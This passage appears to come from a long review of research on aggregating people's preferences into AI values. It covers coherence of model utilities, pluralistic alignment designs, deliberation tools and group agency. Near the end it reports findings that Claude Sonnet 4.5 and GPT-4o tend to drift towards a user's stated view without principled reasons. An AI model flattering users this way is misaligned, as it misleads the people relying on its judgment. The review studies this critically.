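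Mazeika and colleagues then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome x follows a bell curve with average μₓ and variance σₓ². The chance that the model picks x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. They tested the fitted utilities on choices they hadn't used for fitting.

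The fitted utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. Cycles among three outcomes also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were made by coin toss. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

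These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Wasson and colleagues. A set of seven principles contains 35 sets of three, and a cycle in any one of them prevents a consistent ranking of all seven. If each set of three independently had a 1 per cent chance of a cycle, about 30 per cent of the sets of seven would contain at least one. Mazeika and colleagues' list also includes outcomes that are easy to compare, such as receiving $10 and receiving $500,000, while Wasson and colleagues grouped wrongs of similar severity.

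The two groups also interpret the effect of option order differently. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models always picked "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference. They interpret this as indifference under a forced choice, and averaging over both orders turns it into an even split. Their utilities fitted the models' choices better after this correction. This explanation is reasonable when the options are close in value, but Wasson and colleagues' results show that averaging can also hide real inconsistency.

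How well a utility function fits also depends on the subject. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing between investment portfolios scored from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000 on a measure of freedom from cycles, though they violated a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for an item. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. The models were judging a user's preferences, so the result doesn't show whether their own preferences were consistent.

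### Retraining a model towards a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a group. They simulated a citizens' assembly, in which a cross-section of the public considers an issue and votes on it. For each question, a large model played six citizens, whose ages, jobs, incomes and other characteristics came from American census data, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each outcome as often as the citizens had.

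The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it hadn't seen in training, and its political bias fell visibly. On open-ended questions, it picked the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a group's votes and extend them to new questions. But the citizens were simulated, and their votes may reflect how the large model represents such people's views. High agreement with the votes also doesn't show that the new preferences are coherent, because the assembly's majorities could contain cycles. Each question went to a separate group of six, so chance differences between groups could produce more cycles.

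### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without showing how a model would choose in new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the alternative. If it doesn't, but does prefer the improved version to the original, its preferences form a cycle.

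Ajayi and colleagues had models choose between each version of an outcome and the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. They counted how often a model picked each version and checked whether the count ever fell as the outcome improved. On average across 16 model configurations, the count never fell in 59.5 per cent of cases. But when the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

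The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure, but it is also lenient in that a model that rejects all seven passes, since a flat line never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its choices showed a statistically clear trend in only 58 per cent of cases, the lowest share of any configuration.

Larger models weren't always more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

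Scores were lowest on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in their training data on subjects where people disagree. This would fit the worry about aggregation, but the evidence is limited because only one outcome was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

### Several rankings inside one model

A model that draws on many people's views might behave like a group of voters, each with a consistent ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven models with publicly available weights. One task used dilemmas in which a runaway car must kill one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

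Random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies in nearly all the cases tested. Assuming instead that each answer came from one of several consistent rankings, picked at random, usually predicted new comparisons at least as well, and the gains on the car dilemmas were among the largest. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's answers to those dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required close to the method's maximum of five.

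Chawla and colleagues conjecture that these rankings come from the many authors and annotators behind a model's training data. However, a single ranking also could not explain how several models ordered American cities by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in another. A city's population is a matter of fact, so patchy knowledge can produce the same pattern as moral disagreement. Using a stricter test, Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings could account for only 13 of their 60 sets.

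### Rewording the question

An assistant's advice could also change with the wording of a question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of moral dilemmas from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Superficial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as one would expect from asking the same question again. Telling the same story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent. An assistant might therefore judge a padded expense claim differently if a colleague describes it than if the person who padded it does.

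Newer models may be more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true rates could differ from the measured ones by about 20 percentage points. Telling a model which ethical theory to follow doesn't necessarily help, since *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports significant inconsistency among leading models even within a single school of thought.

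In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned the use of surveys to measure a model's cultural values. They tested whether results stay stable across survey designs, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether models reliably adopt a culture's perspective when asked. They found significant limitations in these surveys and called for systematic checks before relying on them.

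Mazeika and colleagues had run some checks of this kind and found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities stayed similar across seven languages and across changes in spelling, phrasing and option labels. Both findings can be true, because averages can stay stable while individual answers change. Stable averages may be enough for a researcher comparing models, but the woman asking about her survival figures needs the individual answer to be stable.

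### When written principles conflict

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on conflicts between the principles that developers write down, using more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a model to put one value ahead of another. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated the written specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording and too little detail about what makes one answer better than another.

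This measures disagreement between models, not contradictions within one. A model that always put honesty above kindness would be consistent even if the other eleven did the opposite. But the results confirm that conflicts between principles affect models' behaviour. Models from different developers also differed systematically in how they ranked values, so something besides the text must help determine which value prevails.

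### From choices to behaviour

Consistent choices on a questionnaire may have little effect on what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition.

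Blind judges preferred work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly only 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred work done when the model was urged to try harder 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better. A conscientious employee might work equally hard for two charities while preferring one of them, so the result doesn't prove that the models' preferences are meaningless. But it does show that a well-fitting utility function needn't predict how hard a model will work for outcomes it ranks highly.

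### Where the consistency comes from

When a model's choices form a ranking, pooled human feedback is only one possible source of it. Feedback could contribute because a reward model's scores can't put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The ranking could also come from the model's size, from training it to play a single character, or from pretraining, in which it learns to continue text.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data might be the reason. Comparing finished models can't settle this, because developers also use similar methods and data later in training. Some of the preferences they found are unlikely to reflect anyone's deliberate feedback. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

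Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed models through the later stages of training in *Value Drifts* (2025). The first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely set its views. A small Llama 3 model became much more neutral about immigration after training on people's conversations with GPT-3.5, but more supportive after training on a different set of examples. Later training on people's preferences changed these views little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's views too.

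In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent. On the questions covered in training, all five sequences of training methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data. This could make a model trained on a divided public sound more like one side, but it needn't make the model coherent, since a group's majority answers can contradict one another.

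Ajayi and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after test of consistency when they compared two versions of GLM-4.5. The version with only pretraining passed their test 10.1 per cent of the time, and the finished model without reasoning passed 79.5 per cent of the time. But they scored the pretrained version from exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. They scored the finished model from counts out of 20 choices, which often tie. On a measure less sensitive to small dips, the two versions scored about the same, at 0.964 and 0.957 out of 1.

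Later training can also reduce consistency. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), leading models answered factual questions consistently however researchers framed them, while models given extra training on narrow data were much less consistent. Some changes to that training restored consistency.

None of these experiments separates the effects of pretraining, size, character training and pooled feedback. A better design would train several copies of one pretrained model on the same prompts and number of examples, and vary only the source of the feedback. One copy could learn from a single person's comparisons, another from a group's majority verdicts, and a third from verdicts each given by a randomly chosen member of the group. A fourth could learn to play one consistent character. Researchers would run the experiment with two groups, only one of which has majorities that form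 a cycle, then repeat it with models of several sizes and with different pretraining data.

Researchers would have to score every copy the same way, on new questions, and examine the results for each wording and order before averaging them. If the pretrained model were already as consistent as its trained copies, feedback wouldn't explain their consistency. If only the copies trained on the cyclic group were inconsistent, pooling would be the likely cause. If those copies were consistent, training would have produced a ranking that the group never had, and researchers could check which of the group's majority preferences it contradicted.

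## Designs that keep disagreement instead of merging it

If merging people's opinions can make an assistant inconsistent, a developer could try to keep them separate. Pluralistic alignment covers designs that keep human disagreement visible in a model's behaviour. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

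### One question answered in three ways

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the three kinds with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50 per cent of people want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change.

| Kind of pluralism | What the assistant does | Test of success |
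|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions | Every reasonable position appears |
| Steerable | Answers from a viewpoint the user names, such as priority for people with limited mobility | The answer follows from that viewpoint |
| Distributional | Gives one position at a time, in proportions of 50, 30 and 20 per cent | The proportions match the population's |

In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

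Each kind of pluralism requires the developer to make a decision. For Overton pluralism, the developer decides which answers count as reasonable, and a poor choice gives fringe claims the same standing as serious ones. For steerable pluralism, the developer decides which viewpoints users may request, and a request for a label such as "rural voter" may produce a stereotype. For distributional pluralism, the developer chooses a population for the model to match, and the model will repeat a harmful opinion at the rate people in that population hold it.

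Matching a population's overall split of opinion can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 per cent of people favour option A and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two figures gets the overall split right but misrepresents both groups.

None of the three designs ranks the options on behalf of everyone, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule them out. An Overton model produces no collective ranking at all. A steerable model makes each user a dictator within her own conversation. That is harmless if she wants help with her own speech, but if the answer affects anyone else, Sen's problem about other people's business returns. A distributional model in effect picks a resident at random and gives that person's answer, so nobody is a permanent dictator or can gain by lying about her favourite.

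But random picking can produce contradictions if the model picks again for each question. Two of Ana, Ben and Chloe thought survival figures would seriously harm a sick woman, two thought preventing such harm outranked her wish to know, and one wanted to withhold the figures. A model that picked each answer separately, using these shares as the odds, would contradict itself about 48 per cent of the time. It could avoid this by picking one person and giving all of that person's answers, but a survey that reports only the totals for each question doesn't show which answers came from the same person.

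Now suppose the city lets the assistant operate the barriers that close a street to cars. An Overton assistant can list the three positions, but the list doesn't settle whether to lower the barriers. A steerable assistant has to wait for someone to name a viewpoint, so the decision goes back to whoever is allowed to instruct it. A distributional assistant could close the street on a random half of days, so delivery drivers couldn't plan around the closures. The Overton and steerable assistants have no view of their own, and the distributional one acts on different residents' views at different times.

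### Six advisers and an editor

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built a system that can work in all three ways. They made six copies of a small language model and trained each on different political writing, namely news or social media posts from the left, the centre or the right. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment. A main model, usually a larger one, then uses the comments in one of three ways:

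- To show a range of views, it reads all six comments and writes a single reply based on them.
- To adopt a viewpoint, it picks the comment that best reflects that viewpoint and bases its reply on that comment alone.
- To match a population, it works out how likely it would be to give each answer after reading each comment, then averages these probabilities, giving each community a weight such as its share of the population.

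Suppose two communities make up 60 and 40 per cent of the population. If the main model favours expanding car-free streets with 70 per cent probability after reading the first community's comment and 20 per cent after reading the second's, the weighted average is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 per cent.

Developers can use this method with a commercial model that they can't retrain, and can add a neglected community by training one more small model. On average, the system's replies covered 68.5 per cent more of the values that a reference dataset lists for each situation. The improvement was smaller when Feng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer American survey questions as a particular social or political group would. It gave the group's most common answer 56.4 per cent of the time with the community models and 53.1 per cent without them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large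 Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler successor, in which a single small model learns to give the range of views.

The six community models are separate sources of opinion, but the user reads only the main model's output. When the main model writes a summary, it sets how much space each comment gets. When it averages probabilities, it applies an aggregation rule whose result can depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. The average also doesn't determine what to do with the barriers. If the city tells the system to take the most probable answer, the system is again using a rule that can choose an option most people rank last.

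### What training does to the range of views

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes models less like the varied populations they learned from. They compared models' answers to opinion polls with people's answers, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. After post-training, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 in one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) likewise found that instruction-trained Gemma and Qwen models gave less accurate probabilities than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons. Its proposed training method gave the best results in nine of 15 cases.

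*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes a version from each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. A finished model that reasons before answering kept 38 per cent of the pretrained version's variety, and one that answers directly kept 34 per cent. On PRISM, which includes many contested topics, the reasoning model kept 22 per cent.

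This measure compares texts, not the positions expressed in them. In a separate test, the reasoning model's replies on PRISM still tended to contradict one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent. This is a problem for distributional pluralism in general, because a model that faithfully reproduces the views of a divided public may give the same replies as an incoherent one.

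*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* explains the loss of variety more favourably. According to the paper, most of the variety is lost because training removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and produces longer replies, which combine what the pretrained model would have spread over several. On this account, training replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that single replies from language models covered fewer than half of the viewpoints on contested questions. The researchers asked 1,208 Americans for their views on questions from a set of 60, and had them rate how well replies from eight models represented those views. They grouped participants by how they voted on one another's statements, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders, on average, felt mostly represented.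 Each model covered between 35 and 41 per cent of the viewpoints. Only 69 per cent were covered by at least one of the eight models. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better.

Models may be able to produce the missing views even though they rarely do so by default. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose among replies that expressed different values. Their choices varied widely, but 21 models writing in English almost always expressed secular and individualistic values, which matched only 41 per cent of people's scores. In RLHF, annotators can't choose a traditional reply if no model produces one. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four replies representing diverse values, the share of sets containing a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent.

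Heavy training on one view can make a model less able to express other views, as well as less inclined to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question unless told otherwise. With more training, they kept choosing it even when told to take the other side. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed a separate test of recognising which answer expressed which side. A little training in recognising both sides raised one model's success at taking the other side when told to from near zero to over 90 per cent, and it largely kept its default view. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this ability commercial assistants have lost.

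Dierking and colleagues also propose letting the developer set a target for how often each view should appear. Training then settles between that target and the mixture that reward alone would produce. In theory the compromise is geometric, like Dietrich's method of combining beliefs. If reward alone would produce one of two views 95 per cent of the time and the target is an even split, giving the target and the reward-only mixture equal weight produces that view about 81 per cent of the time. The developer chooses the target and the weight, so the method implements the developer's decision about how much to represent each view.

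### Drafting a statement the group can share

A developer can also change people's opinions, or the form they take, before combining them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five.

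Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the drafts that the group sees. The members then rank those drafts themselves, criticise the winner, and rank a new set of drafts that takes their criticisms into account.

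People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, not professionals. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side, rose by about eight percentage points, but it didn't rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions. The revised statements gave minorities 36 per cent of the weight on average, although they made up 29 per cent of their groups.

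The voting rule ensures that near-copies of a draft don't split its support, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the Schulze method as an example. This method compares options through chains of majority victories, and a chain's strength is the vote share in its narrowest victory. In Mishra's cycle, output 1 beat output 2 directly with 55 per cent of the votes, but the chain from 2 through 3 to 1 is stronger, at 70 per cent, so output 2 wins. The Schulze method relaxes Arrow's independence condition, since people's opinions of output 3 help to decide between 1 and 2.

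When three majorities are the same size, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the method produces a tie. The Habermas Machine's main advantage is that it can write a fourth option. For the novelist, it might draft a reply that asks what sort of comment she wants before giving one, and all three might prefer that to their own first choices. Discussion can also bring people's opinions closer before the final vote, which relaxes unrestricted domain in practice. Neither benefit is certain. On Brexit, for example, participants' positions didn't move.

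The machine has no view of its own about the voting age, and doesn't need one to draft a statement that other people endorse. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is a good result for a discussion, but it wouldn't help an assistant at the barriers, which would need one specific enough to follow.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding agreement at each table, and then combining the results ten at a time. However, if each stage required only six votes out of ten, as few as 216 residents could decide the result.

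### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) also uses a language model to draft statements and predict who would agree with them, but it selects a set of statements instead of a single winner. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with 20 people per statement. The method looks for the statement and group of 20 for which the least enthusiastic member's support is highest. It assigns those 20 people to the statement, sets them aside and repeats the search among the rest.

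In a pilot, the researchers condensed the opinions of 100 Americans about personalised chatbots into five statements. If the model's predictions are right, there is no missing statement that 20 people would all rate above some level while rating their own assigned statements below it. A fifth of the population with an unusual view therefore gets a statement of its own, where a majority vote might give it nothing.

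This method gives up Arrow's demand for a collective ranking. The five statements do not have to agree, so the result resembles a parliament elected by proportional representation. But a parliament still has to vote before it can act. Similarly, if one statement calls for closing the street and another for keeping it open, a developer needs a second rule to choose between them, and the usual social choice theorems apply to that rule.

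### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method in which a language model interviews each participant about a difficult case, such as how an assistant should reply to a girl considering an abortion. The model tries to identify what the participant thinks is worth paying attention to in that case, rather than what the participant wants the assistant to say. Participants then see pairs of values and judge whether moving from one to the other would make a person wiser in that situation. The result is a moral graph, with values as points and these judgments as arrows between them.

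The researchers tried this with 500 Americans on three questions chosen to be divisive. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values described by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming experts beforehand.

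The method relaxes unrestricted domain if people's judgments about wisdom are more orderly than their preferences, but they may not be. People could judge honesty wiser than tact, tact wiser than restraint, and restraint wiser than honesty, and the arrows would form a Condorcet cycle. Any procedure that finds the wisest value by following arrows through the graph also violates independence, because judgments about other pairs affect the result.

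A moral graph comes closer than a list of viewpoints to giving an assistant one set of values to act on. In the barriers case, the assistant could look up the value that people judged wisest in that kind of situation, perhaps attention to whether a driver has any other way home. It would still have to work out what that value requires, and it would have no guidance in situations the interviews didn't cover. It could also apply the value without understanding why people find it wise.

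### What people would want if they knew more

Some disagreements rest on mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would predict how each person's wishes would develop under those conditions and act only where the predicted wishes agreed.

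This would deal with cases where people agree for incompatible reasons, like the two people who both wanted a sick woman to hear her survival figures but expected opposite effects. At least one of the two would change their mind on learning the facts.

Acting only where people agree gives up completeness, as does requiring a large supermajority. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to stop the AI than to start it, which treats a yes differently from a no. His proposal relaxes unrestricted domain too, because it relies on reflection to narrow the range of opinions.

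People's idealised wishes may not agree. Two people who learn the same facts may still weigh liberty and safety differently, and reflection may make each of them more consistent while increasing their disagreement. A person's final view may also depend on the order in which she considers the arguments. Yudkowsky recognised that wishes might not converge, and intended the AI to refrain from acting where they didn't. But inaction preserves the status quo, which favours the people who already like it.

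Nobody could check the AI's predictions of people's improved wishes, since the people who would hold them don't exist. Such an AI would be a tool for carrying out those wishes, but how it chose to extrapolate them could matter as much as any moral view of its own.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, instead of everyone's preferences about everything. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on those norms. People who disagree deeply about abortion might still agree that a medical assistant should give accurate information and keep a patient's confidence. A tutor or a legal adviser would have different norms.

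This approach relaxes unrestricted domain by considering only norms that people with different values could accept, and it gives up a single ordering of everything an AI might do. A role also usually specifies what to do when action is needed. The assistant at the barriers would follow the council's timetable and let ambulances through, regardless of people's views about cars. The result could be an instrument, or it could be an agent with duties, like a judge who has her own views but applies a law she dislikes.

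Role norms work least well when people disagree about the role. Chloe objected that machines shouldn't judge art at all, so she and Ana wouldn't easily agree on norms for a literary critic. They would have to negotiate a compromise, and there is more than one way to decide which is best.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared two methods of finding a compromise by asking people which results they preferred. One method adds everyone's utilities, and the other, the Nash product, multiplies them, which favours options that leave nobody with very little. Suppose one street plan gives three residents utilities of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 6. The first plan has the higher sum, 21 against 18, but the second has the higher product, 216 against 100. When the two methods led to different compromises, participants strongly preferred the Nash product's.

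Multiplication also keeps the plans in the same order if we rescale one person's utilities, whereas addition may not. If we multiply the third resident's numbers by ten, the sums change to 30 and 72, and the second plan wins under addition. Each person's scale still needs a meaningful zero, however. In the earlier table of utilities for the novelist's replies, every reply scored zero with somebody, so all three products are zero and the replies tie.

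Harsanyi's theorem also applies to the Nash product. The Nash product isn't a weighted sum, so a group that uses it for risky choices must sometimes violate expected utility theory or reject a gamble that everyone prefers. The experiment shows which compromises people find acceptable, and a developer might reasonably care more about acceptability than about perfect coherence under risk.

### Disagreement within a conversation

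A user may never see the disagreement that a pluralistic design preserves. Suppose an assistant agrees with everyone who tells it what they think about car-free streets. If half of its users want the city to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change, its answers will match that distribution exactly, but no user will hear an opposing view from it.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make this criticism of all three kinds of pluralism, because researchers judge each kind by a collection of replies while a user sees one conversation. They argue that an assistant should also state the limits of any view it expresses, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for good reasons. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, they found that both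 models tended to move towards the user's view and seldom gave a principled reason.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) supports part of the criticism. It compared models' replies with claims people had made in natural discussions and found that models covered fewer of those claims once a user had revealed a belief.

Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that somebody has to decide which reasons count as principled. People will disagree about that decision too. Their proposal also requires an assistant to keep to a position from one message to the next, because otherwise it has no position to change for good reasons or maintain under pressure. Setting out both sides of a dispute, as a reference book can, doesn't meet this requirement.

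### When nobody can wait for agreement

Baum and Slavkovik separate moral decisions into three stages: weighing the considerations, classifying the options as permissible or not, and choosing one. Showing a range of views helps with the weighing but doesn't make the choice. Their moderation program has to either remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph or leave it up, and if it adds a fair summary of the dispute, it has still left the photograph up. If no option seems permissible, a program could take the least objectionable one, ask someone, or put off the decision. They consider handling such cases well to be part of the program's moral competence.

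An assistant at the barriers can't ask the residents each time a car approaches, so someone has to give it a default in advance. Residents who disagree with that default may reasonably ask why they should accept it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, consider an epistemic justification, that the method is likely to find the right answer, and a political one, that the procedure has legitimate authority over the people it affects. They argue that crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and Constitutional AI provide neither for morally controversial decisions, and conclude that accommodating reasonable moral disagreement remains an open problem.

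The political answer applies better to some of the newer designs. A person who helped revise a statement in the Habermas Machine has had a say in it, even if she voted against the final version. But most of the people an assistant affects will never take part in such a process. A city council could give the barrier rule more authority by voting on it and standing for re-election afterwards. The assistant would then be carrying out a public decision, and residents could keep disagreeing about whether it was right.

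## Whether a consistent aggregate has values of its own

An assistant that follows the council's rule about the barriers carries out a public decision. But a group can also reach a decision that few of its members wanted, and the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group organised to do this can have a mind of its own. If he is right, a machine that combines many people's opinions might also end up with views of its own.

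### Pettit's argument

Pettit worked out much of the argument with Christian List. It goes as follows:

1. A group that acts over time has to keep its judgments consistent. A company can't plan if it decides to buy a safety guard and also decides not to pay for one.
2. According to List and Pettit's theorem, no rule that treats people and questions even-handedly, and settles each question by the votes on that question, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments.
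3. The group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. The worker-owned company that votes on each premise even gives up a pay rise that every worker wants to keep.
4. So nobody can find out what the group thinks about a question just by asking its members about that question. Its mind isn't a readout of theirs.

The theorem is a problem for a developer who wants an assistant to follow the public, but Pettit uses it as evidence that groups can be agents in their own right.

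List adds that members' views, taken together, may still determine the group's views. Anyone who knows how the workers voted on the danger, the guard and the loss of pay, and how the company combines those votes, can work out that it will buy the guard. Someone who knew only the workers' opinions about the purchase itself would wrongly conclude that it won't.

The third step depends on what the members think and how much the group has to decide. If the members' opinions can be ordered along a single line, the group can follow the majority on everything and stay consistent. A group that takes a position only when nearly everyone agrees can also stay consistent. The argument therefore shows that a group which must answer every question has to be ready to overrule its members, but not how often this happens.

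List and Pettit describe one way for a group to keep its judgments consistent. The members take a provisional vote and check the result against what the group has already decided. If the two conflict, they discuss which to give up. Such a group does more than follow a formula, because it examines and corrects its own judgments.

The first step also assumes that the group already has goals. The company needs consistency because it has wages to pay and machines to run, but a thousand strangers who fill in a survey have no need to be consistent with one another. Contradictory votes can push an organisation with goals to become more consistent, but they can't turn a crowd into an agent. For an assistant, that pressure falls on the developer, who has to make one system behave sensibly, not on the survey respondents.

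### From a different view to a view of one's own

Disagreeing with its members isn't enough to give a group values of its own. Suppose three people share a house and want it heated to 18, 19 and 23 degrees. Their thermostat takes the average and heats it to 20, which nobody asked for, but the thermostat has no opinion about the temperature. Likewise, a spreadsheet that counted the workers' votes on each premise would produce a conclusion they all reject, and nobody would credit it with values.

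An agent can also have values of its own without disagreeing with the people it learned them from. A woman may share all her parents' moral views and still hold them as her own, provided she understands the reasons for them and would change her mind if those reasons turned out to be bad.

Unlike the spreadsheet, the company acts on its conclusion by buying the guard and adjusting its budget. Somebody also explains the decision on the company's behalf when a worker complains, and when another safety device comes on the market, the company has to apply the same reasoning or explain why the case is different.

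After OpenAI's survey, its staff decided which proposals to adopt and explained their decisions. On Pettit's account, this makes OpenAI a good candidate for a group agent, and its assistant might be only a tool through which it acts. To show that the assistant has values of its own, one would have to find the same kind of activity in it.

The theorem also matters less for machines than for groups. A company consists of people, so one might suspect that its views are nothing more than theirs, and the theorem helps answer that suspicion. The people who shape an AI system influence it but aren't parts of it. If all thousand survey participants changed their minds tomorrow, a model already trained on their answers would reply as before. List acknowledges having no impossibility theorem for AI but argues that none is needed, because nobody has reason to think that a machine's attitudes consist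 of other people's.

A model trained on one coherent person's comparisons could have values of its own as easily as one trained on a divided crowd's. Either model would stay the same if its sources changed their minds, but that doesn't give it values, since the same is true of a printed encyclopedia and its authors.

### Whether group agents are fictions

List thinks a statement like "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" can be about the firm itself and not only its managers, because economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single agent with a goal. Scholars of international relations do the same with states. If the best explanations of something's behaviour have to treat it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one. This reason doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing.

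Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, challenges this defence and asks whether group agency is just a fiction. In another paper, Moen argues that treating groups as agents doesn't help predict or explain what they do, and that List and Pettit underestimate how strategically members behave towards one another.

Ben's false vote in the case of the sick woman illustrates the problem. He gets her the survival figures by pretending to believe they wouldn't seriously harm her, and the group's official belief about the harm changes without any new evidence. What Ben wants and how the group counts votes fully explain the change, but it makes little sense if one treats the group as a single believer.

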